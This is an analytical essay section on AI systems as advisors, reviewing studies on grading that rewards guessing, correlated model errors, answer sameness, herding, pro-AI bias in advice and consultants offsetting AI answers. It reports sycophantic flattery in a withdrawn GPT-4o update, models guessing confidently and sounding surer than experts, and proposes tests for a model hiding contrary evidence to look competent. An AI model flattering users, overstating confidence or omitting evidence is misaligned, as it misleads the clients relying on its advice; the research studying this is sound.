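This grader treats an advisor the way the evaluator treated the actuary who thought delegation was 63% likely to be worthwhile, even though her own signal pointed against it. Both reward the answer that is more likely to be right, even by a small margin, and give no credit for saying how close the question is.

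Kalai and colleagues propose to tell the system, in each question, how confident it must be before it answers. If the target is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A system that is right with probability p then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 50%, a wrong answer costs 1 point, and with a target of 90% it costs 9. With a target of 75% it costs 3 (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3). At that price, the guessing system in the example scores 76 − 24 × 3 = 4, while the one that admits ignorance still scores 70.

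The insurer in the earlier example needs 75% confidence before it delegates, so a target of 75% would suit it. The actuary, who is 63% confident, would say "I don't know" instead of "delegate", and the insurer would learn that her confidence was below 75%. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that penalties should ideally reflect the real harm from errors, but they consider this impractical because harm varies with the user and the task. They therefore recommend stating a target even if it is somewhat arbitrary. One system can then be the best at every target, but if the penalty were unstated, developers would have to choose between answering more questions and making fewer mistakes.

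Kalai and colleagues also want to change the established tests instead of adding new ones for hallucination, because a system that does well on a new honesty test would still lose points on all the others. The organisers of popular rankings may not agree to this, and the researchers describe the issue as partly social.

In the earlier example of a single forecast, ranking spoiled a good scoring rule because the tenth advisor could win by overstating her confidence slightly. This works less well on a test with hundreds of questions. Each guess below the target lowers the expected score, and luck mostly averages out, so a system would rarely reach first place by guessing this way.

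The remedy has limits as a way of improving advice. It covers only questions whose answers a grader can check, which excludes whether a particular insurer should delegate or a particular government should race. A system trained to admit ignorance about birthdays might also do so on questions without checkable answers, but researchers would have to test this. The remedy also treats 76% confidence the same as 99%, and a minor error the same as a disastrous one, as Kalai and colleagues partly acknowledge.

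### Whether brand risk makes developers cautious

Developers may also be cautious because a single bad answer can embarrass the whole company. A consultant who advises twenty clients a year may never have a serious failure. If an AI system answers a million questions and one answer in 100,000 is badly wrong, its developer has ten failures to explain, any of which might make the news. A cautious answer, such as advising an insurer to wait, is unlikely to be reported. On this argument, concern for the brand pushes AI advisors toward honest caution, the first of the three effects, or at least toward caution.

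OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update is some evidence that public embarrassment can outweigh good user ratings. The update had done well with users in tests, but OpenAI withdrew it while experts, former executives and users were voicing concern, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI also explained itself at greater length after Willison (2025), a software developer who writes a widely read blog, had criticized its first statement as "relatively thin". Before the release, however, the good ratings had outweighed the testers' doubts.

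Developers can also build caution into the ratings themselves. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes how DeepMind's researchers in 2022 asked raters whether answers broke particular rules, including one against giving financial advice. Such a rule protects both the company from blame for bad investments and users from bad advice. The example doesn't show which concern led to the rule. The finding that none of the 54 models was extremely sycophantic is also ambiguous, because companies might be protecting their brands or just giving users what they like.

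Caution of this kind needn't make the advice more cautious. A system can say "delegate, but have an expert review the plan first", which shields its developer if the project fails, though most clients will do much the same as if it had just said "delegate". It can also refuse to answer, which leaves the client's beliefs unchanged. But tests give no points for refusing and, if *The Polite Liar* is right, raters mark it down.

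Brand risk also depends on whether people can see the failure. Users could spot GPT-4o's flattery in a single conversation and post a screenshot. Delegation can do slow harm that leaves users nothing similar to post, so fear of embarrassment would make a developer careful mainly about advice that could fail suddenly and in public.

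## Whether AI advisors give the same advice, and whether it is aggressive

If an insurer asks two AI systems from competing developers whether to let software settle claims, and both recommend it, the value of the second recommendation depends on how often the two systems make the same mistakes. Competition for ratings and rankings could make them agree, but so could several other things, and their shared answer could be bold or cautious.

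### How often models are wrong together

Two good advisors will agree on most questions because both are right, so the informative cases are those where both are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second collection of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

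In the first collection, accuracy mattered more than the developer for how often two models agreed on errors. Sharing a developer added 2 points to a pair's agreement, while pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the accuracy effect, because the best models would agree on the true answer and be marked wrong together.

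Most of those models are now out of date, but newer ones show a similar pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared models' errors on *RewardBench*, a test in which a model judges which of two answers is better. The errors of leading models from different developers had a correlation of 0.42, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The correlation was no higher among Google's Gemini models, at 0.40, and it was only 0.07 between leading models and models that anyone can download. The experiment did not identify the cause.

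Scharfstein and Stein assumed that capable human managers tend to be wrong together. If the same is true of AI systems, a client has some reason to think worse of a system that is wrong alone than of one that is wrong along with the market leaders. A developer that wanted its system to look capable would then gain by keeping its advice close to theirs.

For the insurer, shared errors make a second opinion worth less. Suppose it starts out 60% confident in delegating, and each AI system is right 70% of the time:

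| What the insurer hears | Justified confidence that delegating pays |
|---|---|
| One system says "go ahead" | 78% |
| Two say it, with independent errors | 89% |
| Two say it, with errors correlated at 0.42 | 83% |

A client who ignores the correlation ends up 6 points too confident, and the problem is worse with larger panels. Among the six leading models in the same test, the average correlation between errors was 0.44. By the standard formula, six judges with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones.

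Taking a majority vote may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98% of questions, but a client without the answer key could not have known which one.

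Unanimous errors are also more common than the average correlation between pairs of models suggests. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models were all wrong on the same 16 of 480 questions, far more than a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise figures. The size of the gap is uncertain because there are so few cases. But clients are least likely to catch unanimous errors, because no advisor disagrees.

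*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a much higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research. I would give this comparison little weight. If an error is the gap between a forecast and what happened, a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. For events with a 60% chance, two forecasters whose estimates are independently off by about 10 points would have errors correlated at 0.96. A fair comparison would need humans and models to answer the same questions.

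### Sameness when there is no right answer

Much advice has no single correct answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time or a motto for a social media page. They gave 100 requests from real conversations to more than 70 models, collected 50 answers to each request from every model, and reported results for 25 models in detail. A program then converted each answer into a list of numbers, so that two answers with similar meanings scored close to 1 and two unrelated answers scored close to 0.

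In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba produced the same motto word for word. Jiang and colleagues concluded that combining several models may not bring real diversity when the models share training data and tuning.

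*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes how much these similarity scores show. Jiang and colleagues used random pairs of answers, usually to different requests, as a reference, and those pairs scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher than that because they share a subject, length and tone. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and these still scored about 0.7.

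The effect is smaller by this stricter standard. Of the pairs with different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of the original study's pairs. In a new test of 15 newer models, 80% of metaphors about time mentioned a river. People might answer similarly, since they have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how varied human answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

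The method is also weak at comparing advice. "Let the software settle claims now" and "don't let the software settle claims yet" share nearly all their words and would probably score as very similar, though an insurer would treat them as opposites. A study of whether models give the same advice has to record what each one recommends.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that rewording a request made the answers more varied, for example by telling a model to work out what most models would say and then choose something else. A client could get a dissenting opinion on delegation this way. But he would learn nothing about the software from it, because the model would be disagreeing only because it was told to, much as the two contestants disagreed with the consensus only to avoid sharing the prize. He would do better to ask for the strongest case against the plan and judge it himself.

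### Agreement with panels of economists

Since 2011, a University of Chicago forum has asked leading academic economists whether they agree with statements about trade, taxes, finance and other policy questions. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) put 885 of these statements to 15 AI models from five developers and compared the replies with nearly 46,000 from the economists. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, now have successors.

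The best model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, chose the economists' most common answer 65% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 59% of the time but was within one step of it on the five-point scale 97% of the time. So the models largely repeat the consensus on settled questions.

The models matched the economists less well where the economists were divided. Match rates fell on statements from after 2019, but about three quarters of the decline disappeared once Gürdal and Torul accounted for the experts' disagreement and uncertainty. Some of the effect of disagreement is built into the measure. If only 40% of a panel chooses the most common answer, an economist picked at random will also match it only 40% of the time. The models also seldom showed how contested a question was, which is more worrying for a client. On average they rated their confidence at 7.5 out of 10, while the economists rated theirs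 at 5.8. Grok 4.1 had the lowest match rate, 45%, and an average confidence of 8.4.

The answers also differed in strength. This table leaves out economists who abstained, which the models could not do:

| Answer | Economists | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 16% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 41% | 60% |
| Uncertain | 26% | 12% |
| Disagree | 14% | 25% |
| Strongly disagree | 4% | 3% |

The models almost never agreed strongly, but they said "uncertain" half as often as the economists. This resembles Ottaviani and Sørensen's prediction that an advisor who wants to look able can convey which way her evidence points but not how strong it is. A simpler explanation is that developers tune models to sound moderate. Models from different developers also differed a great deal, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 saying "uncertain" 33% of the time and Grok 4.1 less than 1%.

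Experts disagree about whether to hand more work to AI, and few have long experience with it. If the pattern holds here, an AI advisor will give a definite but mildly worded answer and sound about as sure as it does on settled questions.

### Data, tuning or copying

These tests put each question to each model separately, so no model could copy an answer it had just seen. Models could still copy each other more slowly, by training on text that other models wrote. Jiang and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation for the similar answers, along with developers using the same sources of data.

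In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) looked for the stage of training at which answers become alike. Developers first train a model to predict an enormous amount of text, then train it on examples of instructions and good responses, and later on rankings of answers or on whether its answers are correct. Fortier and colleagues examined two families of open models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, whose intermediate versions are public.

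The answers were already very similar after the stage with examples. The later stages, including the one that uses rankings, increased the similarity only modestly. Fortier and colleagues then took Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which had been through only the text-prediction stage, and trained it on 950 examples from an existing collection, to which they had added about 35 metaphors, including one that compared time to a sandwich. The trained model did not use the sandwich metaphor, and it compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. It began using the sandwich metaphor only after the example was repeated five to seven times. But a single example with an image the model already tended to use made that image much more common.

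Fortier and colleagues conclude that the sameness comes from the text the models were first trained on, and that later training reveals and strengthens it. This is evidence against preference ratings being the origin, at least for metaphors in small open models. Earlier research reviewed in *The One-Word Census* (2026) found that training on human feedback makes a model's answers less varied. Both results can be true if feedback mainly narrows answers that were already similar. Nobody has shown that Fortier's explanation also holds for recommendations, where raters could reward answers that match their own opinions.

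### Whether models copy what they see

An AI advisor that sits in on a meeting or reads earlier reports before answering can see what others recommended. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether models follow other people's choices by repeating an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino ran with 32 financial professionals.

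In the experiment, traders take turns buying or selling an asset that will be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees all earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70% of the time. In one version, everyone knows there is news about the asset. The price already reflects the earlier trades, so a trader should follow her own signal. In the other version, the program that sets the price assigns a low probability to news, so it adjusts the price too slowly. A trader with a signal knows there is news and can learn more from the earlier trades than the price reflects, so she should sometimes buy even though her own signal is bad.

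Hansen and Lee used four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. All of them are now several generations old. In the first version, they followed their own signals in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. The results for the second version, from Hansen and Lee's 2026 update, also include models that received extra guidance on how to maximise profit:

| Behaviour | Professionals | Models | Models with guidance |
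|---|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal in both cases | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Would make the same trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0% | 59% |
| Followed earlier traders when it was profitable | 4% | 0% | 47% |

The cases in the last row are included in the second. The unguided models relied on their own evidence because they ignored everyone else's. For instance, after four purchases and one sale, the price was 62. Given a bad signal, the asset was still worth 83 on average, so a trader with that signal should have bought it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated a value of 30 from its own signal alone and chose to sell.

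Guidance partly changed this. Following the crowd would have been profitable in 82% of the guided models' decisions, and they did it in 47%. They never followed it when that would have lost them money, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15. So these models did not herd by default, but extra instructions made them do so about half the time. A bank or insurer that tells its AI system to consider what other advisors say would be giving similar instructions.

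The experiment did not measure concern for reputation, since the traders earned money from the asset and nothing from looking able. The guided models joined an informational cascade. But these models did not copy visible answers by default, so copying probably isn't the main reason AI systems agree.

### What would identify reputation as the cause

Shared text, similar tuning and concern for reputation can all lead an AI advisor to repeat what the trade believes. To separate these causes, a researcher could give a model evidence against the trade's view and ask it to report the evidence along with its recommendation. Suppose the trade is 80% sure that delegating is worthwhile, and the prompt includes a failed pilot project, evidence as strong as the actuary's contrary signal. If the advisor's only aim is accuracy, it can still recommend delegating, because that remains the better bet, but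 it will mention the failed pilot, whereas an advisor that aims to look competent will leave it out.

The omission could also be carelessness, so the researcher would need to change the reputational stakes while keeping the evidence the same:

- The prompt could say that the client will learn how delegation turned out, or that he never will. An accurate advisor would answer the same way in both cases. One that is protecting its reputation would conform more when the client will never know.
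- The prompt could say that the other advisors read the same pilot report. By Yan's prediction, an advisor that is learning from the others should then follow them less, and a reputational herder should follow them more.
- The researcher could compare versions of one model from before and after training on ratings. If ratings are how reputation reaches the model, the omissions should become more common at that stage.
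- Researchers could train two copies of a model on ratings from people with opposite views about automation. If the copies then hide opposite evidence, the raters' beliefs caused it.

The two tests that rely on wording in the prompt are easy to run but hard to interpret. Models are trained on a great deal of text about consultants and their careers, so a model may imitate a nervous consultant even if its training never rewarded this. Hansen and Lee found signs of such imitation. When a red signal meant good news and a green one bad news, the models followed their signals in 51% of decisions, down from 99%, apparently because people associate red with bad news. A sentence about reputation might also have no effect, since changing the models' stated pay from nothing to a million pounds per unit of profit barely affected their choices.

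Comparisons between training stages are therefore better evidence, but they are harder to arrange because developers rarely publish intermediate versions of their best models. None of the studies of sameness described here included such a comparison, so they don't show whether reputation contributes to sameness.

### Which way the shared answer leans

Aggressive advice here means advice to hand over more work to AI or to race faster. The closest evidence is about how models judge AI as a subject. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested 11 models, including two from the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models were first asked 100 questions about investing, studying, careers and start-ups, such as "What are the top 5 investment sectors right now?" AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first when it did. It was in nearly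 every list of subjects to study or businesses to start, in 61% of career lists and in 41% of investment lists.

There is no correct number of times to recommend AI, and Trabelsi and colleagues treat these figures only as a measure of prominence. They add that asking for the "top" options "right now" makes models recommend AI more often. So they also asked the models for estimates they could check.

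The first was salaries, tested against American government records of 2,004 jobs, half of them in AI. The models overestimated pay by 11% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for similar jobs outside AI. Changing only the job title, from the non-AI one to the AI one, raised the estimate by 10%, although the recorded pay for the AI jobs was less than 3% higher. I think this is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. The records give the "prevailing wage", a standard rate for a type of job in an area, and Trabelsi and colleagues had matched the jobs on occupation, state and wage level, so the records could hardly show a large premium for AI skills even if employers pay one.

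The second estimate was how many degrees and certificates a college programme would award in a year, which can be checked against records of actual awards. Compared with similar computing programmes, the models overestimated AI programmes by 28%, or by 15% when they had the previous year's figure. The models therefore seem to overestimate AI most when they have the least information about the particular case, as one would expect if they were relying on a general assumption that AI is growing.

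All 11 AI models leaned towards AI in both estimates. Under Morris's model, an AI system might instead have played AI down to avoid seeming to sell its developer's products.

A model that recommends AI as a subject may not advise people to delegate work to it. It could recommend a degree in AI and still tell an insurer to keep its claims handlers. Trabelsi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bo, Mok and Anderson on a more closely related question, whether models favour algorithms over human experts. Its title reports "inconsistent biases". The method of swapping job titles would also work well for testing advice about delegation. A researcher could describe a service that settles claims, call it an AI system in one version and an outside firm in the other, and give the same cost and error rate in both. Any difference in the recommendation would then come from the label.

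### Advice about money

*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) compares AI advice on personal finance with what people do without it. The researchers asked 1,000 Americans to write requests for advice on spending and investing. They sent versions of these requests to GPT-5.2, used a second model to turn the answers into amounts, and simulated what would happen to people who followed the advice all their lives. They report similar results for Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

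The advice was bolder than people's own behaviour in one way and more cautious in others. Almost everyone who followed it would own shares, which many people don't, but through diversified funds instead of single companies or cryptocurrency. The proportion in shares would fall with age after 45. Nearly everyone would have more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, whereas many respondents of all ages had saved little. People who followed the advice would also cut their spending sharply after losing a job, even when they had enough savings to avoid this, and would spend too little in retirement.

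This is close to what textbooks recommend, so it looks like another case of a model repeating the expert consensus. Where that consensus is sensible, following it helps most clients. Men were also advised to hold a higher proportion of shares than women. About two thirds of the gap came from differences in what men and women wrote in their requests, and the rest appeared when Choukhmane and colleagues added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to identical requests.

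Other studies of investment advice are less reassuring. Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025), cited by Trabelsi and colleagues, found that models reinforce investors' biases and raise the risk of their portfolios. The difference may come from the models, which were older, or from how the researchers asked the questions.

These results don't suggest that the models have a general taste for risk. They are moderate about savings, agree only mildly with economic statements, and are enthusiastic about AI. In each case, their answers are close to what much of the public or the profession already says. Gürdal and Torul also found that the reasoning of 13 of 15 models matched that of market-oriented economists more readily than that of economists who favour government intervention, although they used one of the tested models to build that measure. This lean might affect the models' advice on regulating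 AI.

The caution is also mostly in the wording. A manager choosing between delegating and waiting will act the same way whether a model's answer is "agree" or "strongly agree". Caution changes the decision only if the answer is "wait" or the stated confidence is below the level the manager needs. On the economists' statements, the models' stated confidence was higher than the experts'.

None of these studies tested AI advice on whether a firm should delegate work to AI or whether a government should race a rival. If the pattern holds, a model would favour delegation in a trade where most published opinion favours it. Its advice on racing might depend on whether the question resembled an article about technology policy, where calls to stay ahead are common, or one about arms control.

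### When human advisors can predict the AI's answer

If AI systems give much the same answer, human advisors can find out what it is before they speak. The insurer's consultant, for example, can ask a chatbot herself. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) works out how this would change her advice.

In their model, the client combines his own expectation, the consultant's figure and, if he consults one, the AI's figure, weighting each by how much he trusts it. The consultant wants his conclusion to land on a target, which may be her honest estimate. She knows what the AI will say but not whether the client will ask it. Her best figure is

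target + (target − client's expectation)/r + Δ × (target − AI's figure)

where r is how much the client trusts her compared with his own expectation. The middle term makes up for the weight that he puts on his own expectation. The last term pushes against the AI, and its strength is

Δ = (1 + 1/r) × pt / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p]

Here p is the chance that the client consults the AI, and t is the weight he gives the AI divided by the combined weight he gives the consultant and his own expectation.

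Suppose the client expects the software to save 10% of costs and the consultant honestly agrees, but she knows that AI systems will say 20%. The client trusts all three equally, so r is 1 and t is one half:

| Chance that the client asks the AI | Consultant says | Client concludes if he asks | Client concludes if he doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | – | 10% |
| 50% | 6.9% | 12.3% | 8.5% |
| 90% | 2% | 10.7% | 6% |
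| 100% | 0% | 10% | – |

The consultant says 0%, which she doesn't believe, so that the client will end up with the figure she does believe after he also asks the AI. This works perfectly if he is certain to ask. If she can't be sure, she has to compromise, and he ends up too optimistic when he asks the AI and too pessimistic when he doesn't. So a client who never uses AI gets worse advice because other clients use it.

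The consultant pushes hardest when the client's trust in the AI is moderate. If he hardly trusts it, she has little to offset, and if he trusts it far more than her, her advice makes little difference. When the chance of consultation is 50%, she pushes hardest if the client gives the AI about 1.4 times the combined weight he gives her and his own expectation.

The consultant gains nothing by standing out, though to an observer this looks like anti-herding. Concern for her reputation would restrain her, because a client who later sees savings of 10% will remember that she said 2%. Liu and Sinchaisri include a penalty for moving away from a reference figure, which would fit this case if the reference is her honest estimate. A larger penalty would keep her closer to that estimate.

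The client here takes every figure at face value. A client who understood the advisor's incentives would realise that a forecast of 2% meant 10%, and could correct for it if he knew how likely she thought he was to ask the AI. He could also show her the AI's answer and promise to adopt her final estimate unchanged, so that she would have nothing to offset.

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting game with 69 people, who made a first guess about a city's services, received advice and then revised their guess. When the advice came from two AI sources, people gave their own first guess about a third of the weight. A program then adjusted one source's advice to cancel the other's error, assuming that people would weight the two sources equally and ignore their own guess. Final forecasts became more accurate on average, though errors remained. The game shows that offsetting can work, but it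 didn't test whether human advisors do it, because a program made the adjustments.

Trabelsi and colleagues' estimates suggest that AI systems overrate AI. If they do, the human advisors most likely to push back are those who think delegation is riskier than the AI says. Their warnings would become stronger than their evidence, and clients would hear more disagreement between an enthusiastic AI and an alarmed consultant than their honest views justify. A client who had learned to discount such warnings might then ignore one that the consultant meant literally.
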